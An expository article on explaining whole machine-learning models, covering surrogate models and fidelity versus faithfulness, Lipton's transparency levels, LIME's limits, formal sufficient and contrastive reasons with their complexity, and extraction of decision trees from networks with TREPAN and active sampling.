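# Understanding a whole model: simpler copies of neural networks and models built to be readable

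## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to work out how trained models turn inputs into outputs, and to explain this in a form people can use. A trained model is a function, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) write as b: Xᵐ → Y in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. It takes a record of m features, such as an applicant's age, income and debts, and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". A separate procedure, the learner, produces b from past records with their correct labels. For a neural network, the learner adjusts the parameters, which are the numbers the network uses in its multiplications and additions to compute an output. A large language model has billions of parameters.

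Developers design the training process that sets these numbers, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that people specify how models learn, while training determines what they learn.

Anyone with a network's file can print out its parameters, but they are hard to interpret. In a small loan network, for example, a hidden unit (a component between input and output) multiplies income, debt and age by a weight each, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling every weight into the unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that swapping two units in a layer, together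 with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100! ways, about 10¹⁵⁸. Some networks have further, less obvious symmetries, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). A weight of 0.7 on income therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

Reading whole units instead of single weights helps less than researchers once hoped. Many units are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Training may also produce a procedure that a person would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers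 understood this only in retrospect.

### The applicant and the auditor

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes a loan model whose three inputs are age, income and the ratio of debt to income. The model refuses a loan to an applicant who has little debt but an income below its threshold. "Your income was too low" is a good answer to this applicant, because the model would very likely decide the same way for other people with the same income, whatever their age. This is a prediction-level explanation, meaning an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Most papers call it a local explanation.

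An auditor who has to approve the model needs to know what it does with every possible applicant. A model-level explanation, which most of the literature calls global, describes how a model maps inputs to outputs over its whole range of inputs. Income alone may no longer be enough at this level, because for other applicants the outcome can depend on how income and debt combine. Koriche and Bounia use the pair of features instead, which sorts applicants into groups such as "high income, low debt" where the decisions are consistently positive.

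*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both local and global explanations as simple models that approximate the original well on some region of inputs. For a local explanation, the region is a ball of radius r around one input. For a global explanation, it is the whole region that matters for the task, such as all the inputs on which people intend to use the model.

An explanation of one decision, which an applicant wants, is a poor substitute for the explanation of the whole model that an auditor needs, and people are not good at noticing what it leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine interviewees three explanations of single decisions by a credit-limit model. The participants mostly understood what the explanations contained, but when they wanted information that was missing, they often answered by making a plausible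 assumption. An explanation of the whole model can also be a poor substitute for an explanation of one decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also deals with credit scoring, warns that a bank's client can do little with a table of a model's aggregate weights.

### A copy, or a model built to be readable

One way to explain a whole model is to fit a simpler model, called the surrogate, to the outputs or internal values of the trained model, called the target model. Researchers then read the surrogate in place of the target. A bank might run its network on 100,000 applicants, record the decisions, and fit a short decision tree to them. The tree is a branching series of yes-no tests ending in "approve" or "refuse". It is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the network is trained. The network itself does not change, so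 its accuracy stays the same.

The alternative is to train an intrinsically interpretable model, whose own computation people can read. The bank would fit the short tree directly to its repayment records and use it to make decisions. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between post hoc and "model-based" methods.

Some intrinsically interpretable models are neural networks rather than small trees. These networks have a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities through which a prediction must pass. A loan network of this type might first estimate "stable employment" and "heavy borrowing" and then decide from those two estimates. This explanation of the decision is correct only if no other information reaches the output. The network could, for instance, also encode the applicant's postcode in the decimals of the "stable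 employment" score. It would then have a side channel, a route by which information reaches the output without being represented by the named concepts.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the target model's output on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues compute it just as one computes accuracy, with the target model's outputs in place of the true labels:

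fidelity = (number of inputs on which surrogate and target agree) ÷ (number of inputs tested)

If a tree and a network give the same answer for 940 of 1,000 applicants, the tree's fidelity on those applicants is 94 percent. Fidelity does not depend on whether the applicants repaid their loans, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a network that predicts repayment badly.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate cannot match the original model completely, since one that did would make the original unnecessary. Rudin concludes that if a surrogate disagrees with the original a tenth of the time, one can trust neither the explanation nor the original model. This seems a little too strong for outputs, because anyone who can run both models on a case can check whether they agree on it. But even when they agree, they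 may have reached the output in different ways.

That further property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the target model performs, beyond matching its outputs. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race, though both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate containing the rule "predict arrest if the person is black" could therefore match such a model's predictions fairly well while misdescribing how the model computes them.

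Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. They also identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is useful for finding errors, because if a surrogate's decisions differ from the target's, something in its account is wrong. But matching predictions don't prove matching reasoning, even for ordinary programs, since many different procedures for sorting a list return the same sorted list.

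Testing faithfulness therefore takes more than counting how often the surrogate and the target agree. In Rudin's case, one could edit the race entry in a record, hold age and history fixed, and see that the surrogate's output changes while the target's does not. The corresponding tool inside a network is ablation, which means removing or fixing part of a model to see how its output changes. Researchers use it to check claims about circuits, the small sets of units and connections that each carry out one behaviour. Disabling a correctly identified circuit should damage that behaviour. None of these tests is conclusive on its own. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

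Rudin recommends using intrinsically interpretable models, which supply their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which a language model draws on other words in a text. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a critic can therefore always find a counterexample.

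### Lipton's three levels of transparency

The discussion so far doesn't define what makes a model readable to a person. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three levels at which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability applies to the entire model and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. A linear model with five non-zero weights easily meets this requirement. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to only several orders of magnitude.

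A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic. Lipton also warns that the weights of a linear model, which look easy to explain, can depend on which other inputs the model has. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

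Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

A model can do well at one level and badly at another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's scheme, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It classifies additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature and sum the results, as decomposable. The whole sum is too much for a person to work through, but anyone can plot and inspect a single curve.

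Lipton also distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the computation for one prediction. These can differ greatly. If every path through a decision tree has 20 yes-no tests, one prediction takes 20 steps, which a patient person can follow, but the whole tree contains 2²⁰ − 1 tests, a little over a million. The refused applicant can trace the path that led to the refusal, but the auditor needs to understand the whole model, which would require a much smaller tree.

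Rule lists have a similar problem. In an ordered list, rule 40 applies only to cases that none of the first 39 rules caught, so nobody can understand it without knowing the earlier rules. Guidotti and colleagues note that a list's complexity is usually measured by the total number of conditions in it. They suggest that the average number of conditions evaluated per case would be a more accurate measure, though they concede that it reflects the complexity of the explanation more than that of the model.

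Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable as a class. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is plainly right for simulatability, since a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output takes only eight multiplications. It is less clear for decomposability, because each test in an enormous tree still concerns something recognizable, such as blood pressure or income, while a hidden unit usually does not.

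### Decision simulatability and theory simulatability

Matthew Barnett, in the forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that simulatability rules out too much. If a person can work through a model's decisions in reasonable time, Barnett argues, the model can be no better at its task than a person. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method for playing games that tries out many continuations from the current position and picks the move that fares best. Nobody could beat a strong program by running its search in their head, so the method is opaque under this definition. Yet it is well understood, and most people would want to call it interpretable.

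Barnett therefore separates two notions. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through what it does and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person could study it for a few hours, give up all the materials, and then operate it with a pen and blank paper, however long that took. Tree search has theory simulatability, but a large neural network does not, because nobody can memorise the weights and without them the person would not know how to proceed.

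Commenters on Barnett's post challenge both his argument and his definition. One argues that a model could be both superhuman and simulatable if training found a radically simple rule that no one had thought of, but grants that deep learning does not work this way. Another objects that large decision trees also fail the pen-and-paper test, because nobody could remember all the questions, and Barnett agrees. A third suggests that a network could pass the test if a person kept the training data, learned the training algorithm and the random number generator, and retrained the network on paper. Barnett replies that this makes the training process transparent but makes the model no more transparent than before, which is close to Lipton's reason for separating algorithmic transparency from the other two levels.

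The most serious objection is that theory simulatability has little to do with simulation. Given enough time and paper, a person can execute any program by hand, including a neural network. Tree search differs in having a short description, so "compressibility" would be a more natural name for the property. Barnett partly concedes this and suggests "practically simulatable" as a better phrase. He means what a person could do after an hour of study, which would include playing games by tree search but not classifying images from a network's weights.

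The commenters then find a difference between the two ideas. The standard measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. An algorithm could have a very short description that nobody finds in the time available, so it would be compressible but useless to the person with the pen. The commenters settle on a variant called Kt complexity, the minimum of len(p) + log(t) over all programs p that produce the object in time t. It suits the purpose because, with the logarithm in base 2, 2 to the power Kt is roughly the time a systematic search through all programs would need to produce the object.

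If compressibility is the right interpretation, it also limits surrogates. A readable surrogate is a short description of a large model. If the function the model learned has no exact short description, every short surrogate will give a different output from the model's for some input.

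## What explanations of single predictions leave out

A short description of a model may be accurate near one input even if it fails for others. To explain the output for a single input, researchers can fit a local surrogate, which is a simpler model that copies the original only near that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for fitting one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

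### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose the target model sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and someone wants to know why it labelled a particular post "atheism". LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes several thousand variants of the post by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the target model f on every variant z and records f(z), the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original post x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant with two words missing counts for more than a variant with fifty missing.
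4. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a linear model g with one coefficient per word, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all the variants.

The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on a word means that deleting the word from this post tends to lower the probability of "atheism".

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those posts were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. So a single explanation can expose a serious fault in a model.

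LIME's explanation depends heavily on the width of the neighbourhood, though. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted linear surrogates to a small neural network around one input, using neighbourhoods of different sizes. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in narrower ones. The feature can therefore appear to count for or against the prediction depending on the neighbourhood, even though each coefficient correctly describes the best-fitting line there.

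In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu consider LIME's default width of ¾√n, for n features, too large to be truly local. They compared LIME's surrogate with a neural network's probabilities on a wine dataset with 13 features. The root mean squared error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at the default width. The error at the default width is very poor, since a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. A surrogate made of several joined linear pieces, fitted to samples drawn closer to the input, reduced the error at the default width to 0.202. *GLIME* (2023) also reports that many of LIME's samples lie far from the input being explained.

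### Why many local explanations do not add up

Even an accurate local surrogate describes the model only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped to convey the whole model by showing people a well-chosen set of explanations. Their method, submodular pick, first scores each feature by its total weight across all the explanations. It then selects inputs one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the highest total score from features not yet covered. Crowd workers who saw six posts chosen this way were better at picking the classifier that would do well on new web pages than workers who saw six random posts. But even a set that covers all the important features doesn't show what the model does with inputs far from the explained ones.

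Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that no number of explanations closes this gap for complex models. They represent what a person already knows about a model as the set of functions it could be. Seeing the model's predictions for some inputs rules out some of these functions. They call an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

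Gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each feature at one input, are uninformative if the model might be any differentiable function. Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of gradients. SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory, are uninformative if the model might be a decision tree of any depth. Both results hold for any finite number of explanations, because one can always alter a complex function on a tiny part of the input space so that every explanation comes out as observed, without changing the outputs on the sample.

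This standard is strict because it concerns what a person can rule out with certainty. The theorem does not show whether many explanations could make some functions unlikely. The result also changes if the person knows that the model is simple. For example, SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth. But an auditor would have to learn about the depth limit from another source, so local explanations are most useful to someone who already knows something about the whole model.

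An auditor may also distrust whoever supplies the explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs and, for each input, the model's decision, a local surrogate and the region where the surrogate is supposed to hold. To check the surrogates, the auditor needs several sampled inputs to fall in the same region, so the amount of data required grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs in the smallest region.

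The region where a linear surrogate is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Around a point on the outer sphere, any linear surrogate either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. With 20 features, this share is less than one input in a billion.

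### Features that suffice for one input and for all inputs

The result of Günther and colleagues does not apply to local explanations that guarantee the same output throughout a region. Such a rule is informative even if the model might be an arbitrarily deep tree. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study guarantees of this kind for models with yes-or-no features and ask how guarantees for single inputs relate to a guarantee for all inputs.

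Consider a bank that approves applicants who have a stable job (a) and little debt (b), and also anyone who has a guarantor (c):

f(a, b, c) = (a and b) or c

Bassan and colleagues define a local sufficient reason for an input x as a set S of features such that, if the features in S keep their values from x, the output stays the same for all values of the other features. In symbols, f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every input z, where x_S is the values of the features in S taken from x and z_S̄ is the values of the rest taken from z. For an applicant with only a guarantor, the input (0, 0, 1), the set {c} is a local sufficient reason because fixing c at 1 determines the output, whatever a and b are. For an applicant with a stable job and little debt but no guarantor, the input (1, 1, 0), the set {a, b} is a local sufficient reason.

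A global sufficient reason is a set S that meets this condition for every x as well as every z. In the bank's case, only {a, b, c} qualifies. If S leaves out a, the approved applicant (1, 1, 0) could become (0, 1, 0), who is refused. If it leaves out b, the same applicant could become (1, 0, 0), who is also refused. If it leaves out c, the approved applicant (0, 0, 1) could become (0, 0, 0), who is refused. An auditor who looked only at applicants with guarantors could see the reason {c} for every one of them and never learn that jobs and debts matter.

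To connect the two levels, Bassan and colleagues use contrastive reasons. A set of features is a contrastive reason for x if changing some or all of those features, and nothing else, can change the output. Here are the smallest sets of both kinds, those that stop working if one removes any feature, for four of the eight possible applicants:

| Applicant (a, b, c) | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
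| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 1) | approve | {c} | {c} |
| (1, 1, 0) | approve | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| (1, 1, 1) | approve | {a, b}, {c} | {a, c}, {b, c} |
| (0, 0, 0) | refuse | {a, c}, {b, c} | {c}, {a, b} |

Their duality theorem implies that the global sufficient reasons are exactly the hitting sets of the local contrastive reasons for all inputs. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Suppose a set of features S shares no feature with some contrastive reason C for an input x. Then changing only features in C can change the output while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient for x. Conversely, if S is not sufficient for some x, then changing the features outside S can change the output, and those features form a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S. In the table, {a}, {b} and {c} are all contrastive reasons, so a hitting set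 must contain all three features.

The theorem also holds with the roles exchanged. A set of features that can change the decision for every applicant contains at least one feature from each local sufficient reason. For the bank, the smallest such sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

A single prediction can have a very large number of minimal local sufficient reasons. For example, a model with 20 features might output 1 when at least 10 of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, any 10 features form a sufficient reason and no smaller set does, so the prediction has 184,756 minimal reasons. With n features, the number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. However, every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove this by showing that the features shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason.

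This also follows from the hitting sets. If changing several features alters the output, changing them one at a time must alter it at some step. The feature changed at that step is by itself a contrastive reason for the input just before the change, so every hitting set must contain that feature. The minimal global reason is therefore the set of features that make a difference for at least one input. For the 20-feature model, this is all 20.

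Such a list leaves out how the features combine. The bank's rule has the global reason {a, b, c}, but so does a rule that approves only applicants with all three advantages, or one that approves applicants with an odd number of them. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) preserves this information by instead defining a global sufficient reason for an output as a logical formula where every input that satisfies it gets that output. Under this definition, "c" and "a and b" are both reasons for approval, and together they state the bank's whole rule.

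### How hard the smallest reasons are to find

Bassan and colleagues also ask how much computation it takes to find the smallest sufficient set. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

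| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear model, each feature of a given input pushes the weighted sum towards the decision or away from it by a known amount. To explain one prediction, one can sort the features by this amount and keep the strongest until the others cannot reverse the decision. Explaining the model on all inputs requires knowing whether a feature with a small weight ever changes the decision. It does so only if some combination of the other features brings the sum very close to the threshold, and looking for that combination is much like the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard.

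For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier for the whole model than for a single input. A set is sufficient for all inputs if any two leaves with opposite outputs require different values of some feature in the set. An algorithm can check this pair by pair and discard unnecessary features in any order, because there is only one minimal set. For a single input there may be exponentially many minimal sets, and any of them could be the smallest. The same is true of neural networks, for which even checking one candidate set is coNP-complete. Finding the minimal set for all inputs takes only about one such check per feature, so verification programs, which prove claims about a network's outputs, might be able to do this for some networks.

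A set that works for every input often includes nearly all the features, so finding it may not be worth the effort. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the requirement. They draw an input at random, fix its values on a set of features S, redraw the other features and measure how often the output stays the same. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if, on average, the output stays the same with probability at least δ.

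If all eight of the bank's possible applicants are equally likely, {c} alone reaches 0.8125, and {a, c} and {b, c} both reach 0.875. An auditor who accepts 80 percent could report only the guarantor (c). At 85 percent there are two minimal answers, so the answer is no longer unique, as it was under the strict definition.

The relaxed version is nevertheless easier to compute for the whole model than for one prediction. Adding a feature to S never lowers the global average, so an algorithm can start from all the features and drop them one by one until none of the rest can be dropped. For a single prediction, adding a feature can lower the probability that the output stays the same. Suppose a refused applicant has a stable job, heavy debt and no guarantor, which is the input (1, 0, 0). A random applicant is refused with probability 3/8, but one with a stable job is refused with probability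 only 1/4. When the average runs over a fixed dataset, the global algorithm takes polynomial time even for neural networks, while the local problem remains NP-hard, but the guarantee then covers only inputs like those in the dataset.

### Ranking models by the difficulty of explaining them

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed using such results to compare how interpretable different kinds of model are. For a given question, one kind of model is more interpretable than another if answering the question for it falls in a strictly easier complexity class. The paper's example is a journal that accepts and rejects submissions automatically. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the submission accepted, or for a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as that it has more than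 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 points. The author might also ask what share of submissions with certain features the system accepts.

All three questions are easier to answer for decision trees than for neural networks. The first two are also easier for linear models than for neural networks, but counting accepted papers is equally hard for both. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because smallest sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear models and counting is easier for trees. With a finer measure of difficulty and some restrictions on the weights, Barceló and colleagues also show that the smallest-change question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

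This mostly agrees with what people already believed about these models, which is some evidence for the measure. But Barceló and colleagues do not claim it is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they note that it considers only the worst case and depends on the choice of question. A worst-case result describes how difficulty grows across a whole class of models, but a person reads one particular model. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees in general, yet anyone can do it by eye for a tree with five leaves. A computer can find a decision tree's global reason in polynomial time, but nobody could simulate a tree with a million tests.

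Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of features that determines a model's prediction for every input is coNP-complete for both linear models and neural networks with hidden layers. By this measure the two are equally interpretable, even though a person can work through a small linear model by hand but not a large network.

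## Copying a network into a decision tree

Nobody can work through a large network by hand, but a person may be able to work through a small decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs. The task is to find the tree T with the highest fidelity to the network on a given set of inputs, subject to size(T) ≤ k, where k is a chosen limit and size can be the number of tests, the number of leaves or the depth. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead minimises the error of the simpler copy, or surrogate, plus λ times its complexity, so a larger λ gives a smaller but less accurate surrogate. It also warns that a surrogate for the whole model can hide differences in how the model behaves on different kinds of input. If a loan network treats self-employed applicants quite differently from employees, a tree with only a few tests may describe a compromise that fits neither group well.

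Learning an optimal binary tree is NP-complete, as *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes, so most algorithms are greedy. They pick the test that best separates the classes, divide the inputs by its outcome, and repeat the process in each group. An algorithm that learns from data soon runs short of examples. If 1,000 loan records are spread evenly over the 32 nodes at the fifth level of a tree, each node has only about 31 records for choosing the next test. Copying a model removes this limit, because one can invent any number of new applicants and label them with the model.

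### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm based on this idea. TREPAN uses the trained network as an oracle that returns a class for any input. It doesn't need access to the weights, so it also works for classifiers that are not neural networks.

TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test. Suppose it has reached the node for applicants with an income below £30,000 and debts above £10,000. Few training records may satisfy both conditions, so TREPAN generates more applicants who do by drawing a random value for each feature within the path's limits. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each test.

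TREPAN draws each random value from that feature's distribution in the training data, but it draws each feature separately. It can therefore produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Some of the tree's tests may then serve only to copy the network's outputs for these applicants.

TREPAN's tests can combine several features. An m-of-n test is true if at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, "at least 2 of stable job, little debt and guarantor" is one test in TREPAN, but a tree with one feature per test needs five tests to express it. TREPAN starts with the best single condition. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as the classes separate better. It never uses the same feature in two "either-or" tests on one path, because generating an example that satisfies all the tests could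 then be a hard logic problem.

TREPAN also has to decide which leaf to expand next. It gives each leaf n the score

score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs for which the leaf's class matches the network's. A leaf with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A leaf with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first, even though only a quarter as many inputs arrive there. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's overall rate of disagreement with the network, so TREPAN always works on the leaf that contributes most to it.

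*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, attaches a fidelity to each leaf of a surrogate tree, so an auditor can see which rules almost always match the target model and which match it less often.

A node remains a leaf if it very probably covers only one class. With the settings used in the experiments, TREPAN kept querying the network until there was at least 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs reaching the node had the same class. The user can also limit the number of tests, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15.

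They tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples); recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples); and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes (435 members). For comparison, they trained ordinary trees on the true labels with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
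| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were smaller than the C4.5 trees and more accurate on every task, though the difference in accuracy on the promoters task was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate than trees from ID2-of-3, an algorithm that learns m-of-n tests directly from data, so the advantage doesn't come only from using m-of-n tests.

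Two accurate classifiers often agree even if neither is a copy of the other, so high fidelity alone does not show that a tree is a close copy. On protein coding, the network is right 94.1 percent of the time and the tree 91.4 percent, so both must be right on at least 85.5 percent of the examples. The fidelity of 92.4 percent is not far above that minimum. On heart disease the minimum is only 66.3 percent, so a fidelity of 94.1 percent is much better evidence of a close copy. On promoters the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network.

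Counting only tests also makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because an m-of-n test with five conditions takes longer to read than a test of one feature. Craven and Shavlik therefore counted the conditions as well. For protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions in its 10 tests, far fewer than C4.5's 155. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had slightly to considerably more conditions than C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used these counts instead of a test with human readers.

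TREPAC, a more recent descendant, adds a guarantee about the tree's error rate. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to estimate how many examples and tests the tree needs to reach a chosen error rate with a chosen level of confidence. The paper applies TREPAC to classifiers based on BERT, a language model, to study gender bias.

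### Active sampling

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new inputs for each node, but they use ordinary single-feature tests and draw more realistic inputs. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which represents the data as several clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. One cluster might consist of young applicants with short employment histories and another of older applicants with long ones. Inputs drawn from this mixture are less likely to describe a person who could not exist.

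The tests on the path to a node define a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To generate an input for the node, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It picks a cluster at random, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size times the share of the cluster that lies inside the box.
2. It draws each feature from the cluster's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the box.
3. It runs the target model on the result.

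After n such draws, the algorithm chooses the feature and threshold that best separate the target model's classes. An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those outside the box. If one input in 10,000 reaches a node, that method needs about 10 million draws to get 1,000 usable examples.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples n grows, their extracted tree converges to T*, the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree gives the same output as T* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from the fitted distribution. The proof assumes that the distribution is well behaved and that no two candidate tests are exactly tied.

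This guarantee concerns only T*, which may itself be a poor copy of the target model because its size is limited and greedy choices can be bad. Suppose a network approves applicants who have exactly one of two advantages, which are independent and each held by half of all applicants. Testing either advantage alone leaves the approval rate at 50 percent in both branches, so the greedy procedure finds no useful first test and stops at a single leaf that is right half the time. A tree with three tests would match the network perfectly. The theorem's assumptions exclude exact ties like this one, but with near-ties the procedure may still use its first tests on features that hardly matter.

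Bastani and colleagues compared their active-sampling trees with trees from CART, another standard algorithm, which had only the target model's outputs on the original training inputs. Their trees had higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons. For classifiers, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the target's positive cases that the tree finds with the share of the tree's positive cases that agree with the target. For a neural network that classified skin diseases, their tree scored 0.997 and CART's scored 0.964. For a random forest (a set of trees that vote) trained on prostate cancer data, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. On breast cancer data, the gap was only about 0.01.

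An extracted tree is not much use if the next run of the algorithm produces a different one. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a single model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had exactly the same test in the same position. The share was 0.52 with 2,000 samples per node and 0.67 with 20,000, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for born-again trees. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the tests changed from run to run, so a reader shouldn't attach much importance to one test low in the tree.

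The paper also describes an unexpected pattern that a tree revealed in the diabetes model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in the same age and cholesterol group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the model could have withdrawn preventive care from the people who were benefiting from it. The diagnoses were not among the model's 40 most influential features overall, because they mattered only within this age and cholesterol group.

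In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) deliberately gave a model an invalid input. The model predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and one of its inputs was the time until the cancer returned. This input appeared in all ten small trees they extracted and was the first test in six of them.

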